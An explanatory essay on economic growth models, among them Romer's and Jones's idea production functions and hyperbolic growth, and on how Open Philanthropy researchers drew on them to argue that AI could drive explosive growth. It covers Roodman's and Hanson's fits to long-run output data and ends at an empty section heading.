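# Economic growth theory in arguments for explosive growth from AI

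## The growth models the arguments rest on

Economic growth theory tries to explain why output per person rises over decades and centuries, and why it rises faster in some periods than in others. Its models are small sets of equations that relate an economy's output to its machines, workers and know-how. Between about 2017 and 2023, people studying the long-run effects of artificial intelligence used these models to ask what would happen if AI systems came to do the work of researchers, or most work of any kind. Some of them concluded that gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services produced worldwide in a year, could grow ten times faster than it does now, or that AI progress could accelerate itself in a runaway process. In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined "explosive growth" as GWP growth above 30% a year.

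The argument depends most on one equation, which gives the speed of technological progress for a given amount of research. This equation is easiest to understand alongside the older models it corrects.

### Machines, workers and ideas

A production function is a formula for how much output an economy gets from given inputs. A common version is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a third is a typical value. With α at a third, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Doubling machines and workers together doubles output.

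Economists can't measure A directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract what growth in capital and labour accounts for, and call the remainder growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%. Capital accounts for a third of 3% and labour for two thirds of 1%, about 1.7 points together, so TFP grew by about 1.3%. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), the Stanford economist Charles Jones, whose models recur throughout this debate, splits TFP growth into new ideas and changes in "misallocation", meaning people and machines stuck in the wrong uses.

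Unlike the other inputs, ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. The code for a spreadsheet has to be written only once, however many workers use it. Computers are rival, so making a million workers more productive with them takes a million computers.

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics, imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers would double output using the same design. If the firm had also doubled the engineering to 20,000 hours, it could have designed a 30-megabyte drive, and the two factories would produce three times the original amount of storage. Doubling every input, including design work,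 therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer* that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of capital per person. Adding car workers produces more cars, but no more cars per worker. Adding researchers produces more ideas, which can raise income per person because everyone can use the same ideas.

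### From Solow to Romer to Jones

Robert Solow's 1956 model combines a production function like the one above with a rule for accumulating machines. The economy invests a constant share of its output in new machines, while a constant share of existing machines wears out each year. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before but wears out just as fast, so eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines. After that, output per worker grows only if A grows, so accumulating machines cannot sustain growth by itself. A's growth rate is exogenous, meaning that the modeller chooses it, and the model does not explain where better technology comes from.

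In the 1980s economists tried to explain the source of growth within the model. Romer (1994), in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, defines this work by its view that growth comes from the economic system itself, not from outside forces. The simplest version, the AK model, sets α to 1. Output is then proportional to capital, so there are no diminishing returns, and saving a large enough constant share of output gives constant growth forever.

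Romer's 1990 model moved that proportionality into research. Write R for research effort (Romer counted the human capital of the people doing it) and dA/dt for the speed at which technology improves. His equation is

dA/dt = δ · R · A

with δ a constant for how productive researchers are. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is δ·R. If a million researchers produce 2% growth this year, the same million produce 2% growth every year afterwards, because each of them builds on an ever larger stock of ideas. This is the first generation of endogenous growth models: a constant research effort sustains constant growth.

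Romer acknowledged that with A entering the right-hand side this way, "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose this form partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He thought that whether they would diminish later was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not settle.

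The data were unkind to it. On Romer's equation two million researchers should produce 4% growth, and the industrial countries had been adding researchers for decades without any such speed-up. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, made this missing "scale effect" the central objection to Romer's model and its relatives, and proposed a repair. In the notation that Jones now often uses, it reads

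dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

This is the idea production function, and much of the later dispute about AI and growth is about its two exponents.

λ (lambda) measures how well research effort adds up. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers at work doubles the flow of new ideas. At λ = 0.5 it raises the flow by only 41%, because people duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way.

β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. It is easiest to read after dividing by A, which turns the equation into

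growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

With β = 0 and λ = 1, the equation reduces to Romer's model. With β = 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate from a given research effort, and with β = 2 it cuts that rate to a quarter. "Harder to find" here means that a given percentage improvement takes more research. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help researchers make larger absolute improvements, but not by enough to maintain the growth rate. When β is above 1, absolute improvements of a fixed size also get harder. Many papers write φ for the exponent on A, so φ = 1 − β. Assuming λ = 1, Jones's 2021 survey puts β at roughly 0.2 for the density of computer chips and roughly 3 for the US economy as a whole.

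### Steady growth and the need for more researchers

Let research effort grow at a rate n. For technology to grow at a steady rate g, the right-hand side of the last equation has to stay constant. R^λ rises at the rate λn, and A^(−β) falls at the rate βg. The two cancel when λn = βg, so

g = λn/β

When β is above 0, the growth rate of technology moves towards the steady rate λn/β. If technology is growing faster than that, the drag βg exceeds the push λn and growth slows; if it is growing more slowly, growth picks up. For example, if λ = 1, β = 2 and n = 4%, the steady rate is 4% divided by 2, or 2% a year. If technology is growing at 3% a year, the push is 4% and the drag is 6%, so growth slows towards 2%.

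If the number of researchers stops growing, n falls to zero and the formula gives zero long-run growth. Under the equation, a growth rate that starts at 2% a year becomes 2% divided by (1 + 0.04t) after t years, which is 1% after 25 years and 0.5% after 75. Technology keeps improving, but over a century it improves by a factor of 2.2, compared with 7.4 under steady 2% growth.

A shrinking research workforce is worse still, because technology then approaches a ceiling. With the same λ and β and a workforce that declines by 2% a year, Jones's 2021 formula gives a ceiling of about 1.7 times the starting level. Setting β to 0 raises the ceiling to only about 2.7 times the starting level.

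Economists call models with β above 0 semi-endogenous. In these models, research inside the economy drives growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which economists normally take as given. As Trammell and Korinek (2023) write in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, "long-run technology growth requires population growth".

That sentence describes the very long run, and history so far looks different. Research effort can grow faster than population for generations if the share of people doing research keeps rising, but that share cannot exceed 100%. By Jones's rough accounting, population growth supplied only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s. The rest came from changes that cannot go on forever: more schooling, a larger fraction of people in research, more of the population in paid work, and less misallocated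 talent. When those run out, he estimates, growth in living standards will fall towards 0.3% a year unless a new source of growth replaces them. The formula also applies to the whole pool of people who share ideas rather than to a single country, since a country like Luxembourg relies on ideas invented elsewhere.

β matters a second time here, because it sets how fast an economy settles. On Jones's figures, an economy sliding from 2% growth towards 1% covers half the distance in 14 years if β is 3, and in about 200 years if β is 0.2. For a technology with a low β, then, the steady rate may be a poor guide to any period that a forecaster cares about.

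Not every growth economist accepts Jones's repair. A rival family of "fully endogenous" models keeps β at 0 and explains in other ways why growth has not sped up. In some of them, a growing research workforce spreads over more and more product lines, so the effort behind each line stays constant, and so does overall growth. Jones replies that β comes out above 0 even when economists measure it within individual products and industries. In other models, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, perhaps because experiments have to happen one after another. That amounts to a λ near 0, which is harder to rule out because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, economists cannot tell from estimates of the ratio λ/β whether both numbers are very high or both very low. The disagreement matters for AI because artificial researchers would relieve a shortage of researchers, but they may not help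 much if the obstacle is the time that a sequence of experiments takes.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Steady growth is exponential: the growth rate stays the same and so does the doubling time. A quantity growing at 3% a year doubles every 23 years, indefinitely, and it is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises with size. A simple case is

dA/dt = g · A^(1+ε)

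starting from A = 1, with ε (epsilon) some number above 0. The growth rate is g·A^ε, which equals g at the start and climbs as A climbs.

How long does A take to reach a given level? The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sets out the general method. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds up the time that each small gain takes, which is the size of the gain divided by the speed at that point. For this equation the sum (an integral of 1/(g·A^(1+ε)) from 1 up to the chosen level) comes to

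t = (1 − A^(−ε)) / (εg)

As A grows, A^(−ε) shrinks towards zero and t approaches 1/(εg). A therefore passes every finite level before that date. With g = 3% and ε = 0.5, the date is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years away. The table compares this path with exponential growth at 3%.

| Year | Size, exponential | Size, hyperbolic | Growth rate, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.3% |
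| 40 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 7.5% |
| 60 | 6.0 | 100 | 30% |
| 65 | 7.0 | 1,600 | 120% |

The two would be hard to tell apart in noisy data for the first twenty years. The blow-up date is also very sensitive to ε, and moves out to 333 years when ε is 0.1. A tiny departure from exponential growth is enough to produce an infinity in the mathematics, but it may be too far off to matter to anyone alive today.

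A singularity is the finite date at which the model's output or technology becomes infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite. Something that the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit, takes over first, and must do so by the date of the singularity. Proponents of such models claim only that the curve fits for a while and that technology improves a great deal in that time. In the example, growth reaches the 30% threshold for explosive growth in year 60, when A has risen a hundredfold.

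Accelerating growth does not always lead to a singularity. In Ord's counterexample, dA/dt = A·log(A), the growth rate rises without limit but A stays finite at every date. Economists usually write these models with a power of A, which excludes such paths by assumption.

### The returns to research effort, r

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A in the idea production function is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever β is positive, so growth cannot be hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth becomes possible if research effort grows with technology. Suppose AI does all the research, and each improvement in its efficiency lets the same chips run proportionally more artificial researchers. R is then proportional to A, so the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, and the ε of the previous equation is λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β.

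The ratio of the two is the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

Under those conditions, progress accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1. The same ratio applies in an economy of human researchers, where the steady growth rate is r times n and each doubling of research effort eventually produces r doublings of technology. In the example with λ = 1 and β = 2, r is 0.5.

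From here on, r always means λ/β, but other papers use the letter differently. Romer uses it for the interest rate. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, so his r is 1 + λ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5. With λ = 1 and β = 2, λ/β is 0.5 and Ord's r is 0. Both pass 1 where λ equals β, so it is easy to miss that one has been mistaken for the other.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the threshold as an elasticity instead, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They ask whether a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1%, counting every way better technology feeds back into research. In the case just described, this elasticity equals Ord's exponent. Their version has the advantage that the elasticity can vary, so growth can accelerate for a while and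 then stop accelerating.

### Returns to accumulable inputs

A single rule covers most of these models. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, offered it in *Comments on GWP Growth* while reviewing a draft of Davidson's 2021 report. Under this rule, growth depends on what happens to output when all the accumulable inputs, those an economy can increase by reinvesting its output, double together. If output less than doubles, returns are decreasing and growth fades unless something outside the model sustains it, as in the Solow model. If output exactly doubles, returns are constant and growth is steady, as in the AK model. If output more than doubles, returns are increasing and growth accelerates.

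Reinvestment is a share of output, so how fast inputs grow depends on output per unit of input, which may fall, stay constant or rise as the economy expands. Outside factors can also make growth accelerate. Korinek notes, for example, that this happens in an AK economy with a growing population.

Steady growth from accumulation alone therefore needs returns of exactly one, just as Romer's model needs β to be exactly 0. Economists call such a requirement a knife-edge condition. Davidson counted it as a theoretical reason to expect growth either to fade or to accelerate. Korinek gave it less weight, arguing that any theory with predictive power imposes sharp restrictions on the world (he cites Newtonian physics) and that what matters is whether they fit the evidence. Jones's model also has a knife-edge condition, since it assumes that population grows in proportion to its size. He defends this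 assumption on the biological grounds that cells and people reproduce in proportion to their number, and he sees no similar reason for ideas or schooling to grow that way.

Korinek's rule also depends on which inputs can be accumulated, and that can change. Economies already accumulate machines and knowledge. Labour is "not really an accumulated factor at this point", as he puts it, because a rich country cannot use its extra output to produce more workers the way it can use it to build more factories. Davidson's draft had focused on labour and capital. After the review, he rewrote it around accumulable inputs in general, which would include labour if factories could build workers.

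## How growth economics entered AI strategy, 2017 to 2023

The idea that AI could speed up its own improvement is older than most of these growth models, and for decades it involved no economics. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the classic version in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good did not ask whether each improvement would take more work than the last. He assumed, in the notation of the idea production function, that r is above 1.

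Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, brought growth models to the subject of AI. In 2000 he fitted curves to the long history of world output, looking for past jumps in the growth rate that might recur. The following year he added machine workers to a simple growth model and found that growth could become ten or more times faster once computers did most jobs. Hanson chose the pace of technological progress in that model, so the speed-up comes from a rapid increase in the number of machine workers rather than from faster research.

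### Two starting points in 2017

In 2017 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, published a blog post on hyperbolic growth. Scott Alexander explained the reasoning at length in *1960* (2019), a Slate Star Codex post that he labelled very speculative and credited mostly to a conversation with Christiano.

For most of history, on this account, people had about as many children as the food supply allowed. Better technology fed more people, more people had more ideas, and each round came faster than the one before. The loop broke in the twentieth century, when families began having fewer children than they could afford. Industrial economies turned their extra output into machines, and "tractors can't invent things". AI could restore the loop by letting economies turn extra output into researchers again. Alexander thought this would work even if AI were not much smarter than people,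 as long as more spending on computers bought more research. He expected that some other bottleneck would eventually stop the process. In terms of Korinek's rule, labour had stopped being an accumulable input, and AI would make it one again.

In the same year, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones wrote "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. They treated AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation and let it take over tasks in research as well as in production. They also borrowed the ideas of a singularity and superintelligence from writers on AI, and asked which assumptions would produce them and which would prevent them. Unlike Christiano, who offered a guess about what would revive a historical pattern, they set out conditions without making a forecast. The two lines of work met in 2021,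 when Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones both commented on Davidson's report.

### A grant-maker with a budget to divide

Most of the later documents came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which was deciding how much to spend on AI risk. It was interested in AI risk before it began using growth theory. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016), who then led the organisation, announced a plan to make AI risk a major priority that year. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and estimated at least a 10% chance that it would be developed within 20 years. He wrote that without that belief, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

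He had little evidence for the 10% that he could show outsiders. Surveys of researchers collected off-the-cuff answers, and trends in computing power were little help in predicting when AI would gain particular abilities. He relied mostly on long conversations with technical advisers, chiefly Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and conceded that he could not expect to convince readers on that basis. His more detailed definition listed AI that could do all the work of scientists unaided, AI that could do most paid work for about what human workers cost, and transformative surveillance or weapons technology, but it did not specify a growth rate.

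Readers kept underestimating what Open Philanthropy meant by "transformative AI". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser blamed this on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something far smaller. To show the scale of the first Industrial Revolution, he charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history.

David Roodman, a colleague of Karnofsky's, fitted a curve to the long record of world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He acknowledged the influence of Hanson's 2000 paper and of the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 had applied ideas about technological progress to a million years of population estimates. Roodman's curve reaches infinity around 2047. He took this as a sign that the future is unstable and could hold a boom or a collapse, not as a forecast, and he called AI "the most plausible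 channel" for a boom. He tied this to Open Philanthropy's view that a funder should try to lower the odds of the bad paths. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubted that growth had accelerated smoothly. He drafted most of the paper before Roodman's work appeared and drew on discussions with Christiano.

### Cotra's definition and what hung on it

Later in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when transformative AI would arrive. She replaced Karnofsky's historical comparison with a numerical threshold, counting AI as transformative if it makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that output doubles about every two and a half years instead of every 25. She chose a factor of ten because growth had risen by about that much in the Industrial Revolution, from roughly 0.1% a year to roughly 1%, as she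 explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Davidson later expressed her definition as growth of about 20 to 30% a year, which doubles output every 2.6 to 3.8 years.

Defining AI by its effect on growth let her avoid arguments about what kind of system it would be. She told Daniel Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that people would otherwise ask whether the AI had feelings or could love, or whether it would be one program or many. She admitted that the definition gave little idea of what to look for.

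In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Growth theory played little part in these figures. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that could do roughly what a remote worker does, and then estimated when someone could afford it. Her estimates of the computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. To get from an affordable model to tenfold growth, she relied on her and her colleagues' judgement that virtual workers as good, cheap and fast as people would be enough. She asked readers not to circulate the conclusions in brief form because her numbers were still changing and did not represent her institution's view.

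The dates still had practical consequences. She told Filan that the most important threshold was a credible case for a chance in the tens of percent that the technology would arrive within 10 to 20 years. Given such a case, Open Philanthropy would move money to AI from other existential risks, and to existential risks from its other causes. It could also make more specific bets, because it could guess which institutions would build the technology and what methods they would use. A credible case would also help persuade others to join the work.

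If the plausible dates had instead been 40 to 80 years away, slow, general work would have looked better: reaching high-school students, gaining influence in political parties, or spreading habits of careful reasoning that take a generation to have an effect. Cotra said that the people to talk to would then be the parents of future AI researchers.

### Whether economics ruled it out

Cotra's forecast implied an even chance that the world economy would be growing at 20 to 30% a year by 2050, which sounded outlandish to anyone who knew the growth statistics. Critics also had a way to dismiss the forecast without checking her brain comparisons. If economists had good reason to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, transformative AI in her sense could not arrive before then.

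Karnofsky prompted Davidson to investigate, and Cotra guided the work. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson asked whether economic forecasting gave strong reasons to reject Cotra's estimates as too high for an "extraordinary claim". He concluded that it did not.

That conclusion needs only modest evidence. Growth has changed pace before, and if reputable theories disagree about whether it could do so again, economics gives no grounds for ruling it out. Uncertainty about the models strengthens the argument, because a critic can rule out explosive growth only by being confident in a model that excludes it. But the argument doesn't show when capable AI will arrive, or whether it will.

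In the same report, Davidson argued that growth had accelerated until about 1880 because more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. He concluded that "our default expectation" should be that a similar loop, with AI systems in place of people, would accelerate growth again. He added that standard models of modern growth also tend to predict explosive growth when machines can replace workers.

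Establishing explosive growth as the default expectation takes much more. The feedback loop must have caused the historical acceleration, AI must replace people across nearly all of research and production, and the returns to research must be high enough. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), the blog post that accompanied the report, Davidson conceded that most papers on long-run growth instead explain the acceleration by a one-off structural change around the Industrial Revolution. That explanation gives less reason to expect a repeat.

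He put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He got this figure by multiplying a chance above 30% that human-level AI arrives in time by a chance above one in three that explosive growth follows if it does. He also saw at least a 25% chance that growth would slow, with the world economy doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100.

Cotra's 80% and Davidson's "at least 10%" were nominally probabilities of almost the same outcome. They are compatible because Davidson's figure is a lower bound. Cotra had assumed that growth would follow once virtual workers were cheap, whereas Davidson gave that step its own probability, which he put at no less than one third. Yet his blog post presents her 80% both as the chance of human-level AI and as the chance of AI that drives growth of 20 to 30%. These are very different predictions for anyone who doubts that human-level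 AI would lead to such growth. Davidson's report answered an objection to Cotra's forecast but did not provide independent support for a probability as high as hers.

### Karnofsky's essays

Karnofsky brought the argument to general readers in 2021 with the *Most Important Century* series on his blog, Cold Takes. In one essay, he imagined a machine that makes instant copies of people and argued that it would cause explosive economic growth. In modern economies, more output does not lead to more people who can have ideas, and the thought experiment isolates the effect of restoring that link. In another essay, he discussed who bears the burden of proof when someone predicts a change this large.

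Four of the essays condense hundreds of pages of technical reports on when transformative AI might arrive. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky chose a narrower target for these essays than Cotra had used. He called it PASTA, meaning AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology. This shifted attention from growth statistics to research, which the idea production function describes.

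Karnofsky acknowledged weaknesses in the work supporting his argument. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he judged accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the historical data, said he was far from confident of it, and considered how his argument would change if better data overturned it. He also accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he valued the method as a way to set limits on the plausible dates, which can help a funder choose between grants for the next decade and grants for the next generation.

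### From whether to how fast

Christiano had meanwhile opened a different question. In a February 2018 post, "Takeoff speeds", he predicted that world output would complete a doubling over four years before it first doubled in a single year. If so, there would be a period of very fast but visible growth before anything more extreme. He placed the main disagreement in what happens before a superintelligent AI exists, and Yudkowsky and Christiano later argued over the post at length. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is a long-standing writer on AI risk who expects a more abrupt change.)

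Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He thought AI at the end of that interval could very probably disempower humanity permanently, so the length of the interval indicates how much warning people would get.

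He extended Cotra's framework with semi-endogenous growth models, in which ideas get harder to find, and applied them to AI software and computer chips. He credited many of the core ideas to Carl Shulman, a researcher who had also reviewed the 2021 report. Staff at the research group Epoch wrote the code for the simulation, which gave a median estimate of about three years.

In 2021 Davidson used growth models to defend a forecast made by other means, and in 2023 he used them to produce one. With the same estimates of how much computation human-level AI would need, his median date was 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's framework, partly because partial automation speeds up research in his model. Such a forecast depends on the actual returns to research in software and chips, on how fast spending rises, and on how much the tasks that AI can't yet do slow down the rest, so it isn't enough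 to show that some reasonable value of β permits acceleration. Estimates for the whole US economy are a poor substitute for those numbers.

The focus of prediction also shifted away from output growth. Davidson considered measuring takeoff by how long annual GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. He preferred a measure based on tasks, because AI abilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks held back GDP growth. Someone could therefore accept the 2023 account of AI progress and still reject the 2021 account of the economy.

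Later in 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth. They found it plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought that high confidence in it was not yet justified. Both had commented on Davidson's 2023 takeoff report, as had Christiano and Cotra, and Roodman and Garfinkel had reviewed the draft of his 2021 report. Agreement among these writers is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be, although at least one of them, Garfinkel, dissented.

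## Ten thousand years of output data and the curves fitted to them

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years each. People who expect AI to speed up growth often start from this history. The growth rate has risen as the economy has got bigger, so today's 3% a year may be one stage in a long acceleration. The strength of that inference depends on whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps, and on how accurate the estimates of ancient output are, since nobody recorded it at the time.

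### Population and ideas

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a hyperbolic curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates, and the title gave the date of its singularity. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The population scholar Joel Cohen explained this to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and pointed out that the article's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Von Foerster did not expect the singularity to happen. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) interprets the article to mean that he thought social, biological or ecological limits would hold the population down.

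The article's lasting contribution was an explanation of why growth would accelerate. Two colonies of bacteria that each double every hour will still double every hour when mixed, so exponential growth doesn't require the members of a population to affect one another. People affect one another by competing for land, but also by copying each other's inventions. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, takes this ingenuity to be what separates people from bacteria in the article's argument. If copying matters more than competition, a larger population has a higher growth rate than a smaller one.

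In 1993 Michael Kremer turned this into an economic model of the loop that Christiano later described, and tested it on his million years of population estimates. The equations from the first section show when the loop makes growth accelerate. Suppose output is A·P^(2/3), where P is population and the missing third belongs to land, which is in fixed supply. If income per person stays at subsistence, A·P^(−1/3) is constant, so population rises with the cube of technology. Now let research effort be proportional to population. The idea production function then makes population grow at a rate proportional to

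P^(λ − β/3)

With λ = 1 and β = 0, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. With β = 1, the growth rate is proportional to population to the power of two thirds, and growth is still hyperbolic. With β = 3, the exponent is zero and growth is only exponential. Jones's estimate of β for the modern US economy is also roughly 3, so the model's prediction depends on whether ideas were as hard to find in the Bronze Age as they are now. It also depends on land's share, which these figures assume is a third. If the share is a tenth, β has to reach 10 before the acceleration disappears.

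Kremer regressed the population growth rate between successive dates on the population at the earlier date, and did not measure β. On data up to 1960, he estimated an exponent of 1.22, so doubling the population multiplies its growth rate by about 2.3.

The fit breaks down soon after 1960. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, although the population itself has more than doubled.

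### Roodman's fit to world output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used GWP instead of population because he considered output a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. He released a draft of the paper with his essay in June 2020. The paper's data end in 2019.

Roodman took population figures mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and income per person from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates cover the years 1, 1000, and 1500 onwards. For 10,000 BCE he assumed an income of $400 a year in 1990 prices, which is Maddison's figure for subsistence. Four million people at $400 each gives a GWP of $1.6 billion, and the series rises to $73.6 trillion in 2019. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumed income rose and fell with population. Average income in his series therefore falls from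 $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death.

His equation for output Y has three parts:

change in Y = g·Y^(1+ε) − c·Y + random shocks

The first term is the hyperbolic growth from the first section, where ε (Roodman's B) measures how strongly growth rises with size. The second is decay, as tools wear out and people forget skills. The shocks stand for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and their effects compound. An early invention raises output, which raises growth, and may bring the takeoff forward by centuries. Kremer's regression left out this compounding.

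The equation assigns a probability to every possible level of output at one date, given output at the date before. Roodman chose values for g, ε, c and the size of the shocks to make the actual series as probable as possible. He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE and another 10,000 starting in 2019.

Roodman estimated ε at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. On that estimate, the growth rate doubles each time GWP rises about 3.5-fold. Starting from 2019, the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, and the median date for reaching it is 2047. These results describe the fitted equation, and Roodman says that infinite output would break the laws of physics.

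The median date varies with the data:

| Data | ε | Median singularity |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE (his preferred fit) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with ancient figures cut by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with ancient figures raised by up to 172% | 0.62 | 2043 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's GWP series, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

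Large errors in the ancient figures hardly change the projected singularity date, provided the figures are all too high or all too low. Recent data matter more. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median date was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data made it 16 years later.

Most of the actual GWP figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This is weaker support than it sounds, because Roodman fitted the equation to those same figures and the simulated histories vary enormously. Among the 20 he plots in his essay, one takes off by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE.

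He also ran a stricter test, fitting the equation only to data before a given date and checking where the next figure fell in the predicted distribution. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the fit by then included the start of the industrial boom. Since 1960, growth has been slower and steadier than the equation predicts. The errors come in long runs, whereas they would be scattered at random if the equation were right.

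The equation does much worse on income per person. When Roodman fitted it to that series, the median simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BCE. For most of the past 12,000 years, GWP grew because population grew. Living standards barely changed during that time, then rose suddenly. A curve that fits total output well may therefore describe little more than population growth.

Roodman defends the curve on theoretical grounds. Modellers usually get steady growth by setting the growth rate of some input, such as technology or population, from outside the model. When every input responds to output instead, the economy almost always accelerates or decays. Acceleration persists even when ideas get harder to find. If research effort is measured by spending, his fit implies a β of about 0.8 over 12,000 years, compared with 4.0 for the United States between 1930 and 2015. Either value allows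 a singularity in his model, because more output also leads to more people and machines.

In one simulation, Roodman added slowly renewing natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output took off as before, but then the resources ran out and output fell to zero. He hoped this was unrealistic, since people would change their behaviour as supplies shrank. But he used it to argue that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable and can also collapse, and that forecasters who expect growth to settle at about 2.5% a year underestimate the chances of both takeoff and collapse.

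### Hanson's growth modes

The same history can also look like a series of periods of steady growth, separated by jumps in the growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models world output over two million years as a combination of exponential curves. Each curve represents a mode of growth that begins as a tiny part of the economy and eventually dominates it because it grows faster. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and will double every 6.3 years once the industrial mode fully takes over.

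Hanson's curves missed the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his models have eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. He also tested what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. A sum of four exponentials gave a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version gave only 22-fold, and put the midpoint of the industrial transition in about 2060 rather than the 2020 he got from all the data. He concluded that the model's growth rates were more reliable than its dates. Even the growth rate now looks doubtful, since a doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has shown no sign of approaching.

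If the next jump in growth resembles the previous ones, Hanson's preferred model has output doubling every one to three weeks, and he thought the change likely within a century. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that, on Hanson's reading of history, growth may stay slower than a continuous acceleration would imply until a new mode arrives, which could be much faster.

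This extrapolation relies on two or three past transitions. Roodman objects that it has no mechanism. Taken literally, the model implies that every economic revolution was already present two million years ago but was too small to measure until it grew. Kremer's loop at least explains how conditions at one date produce growth at the next.

### What the ancient figures can support

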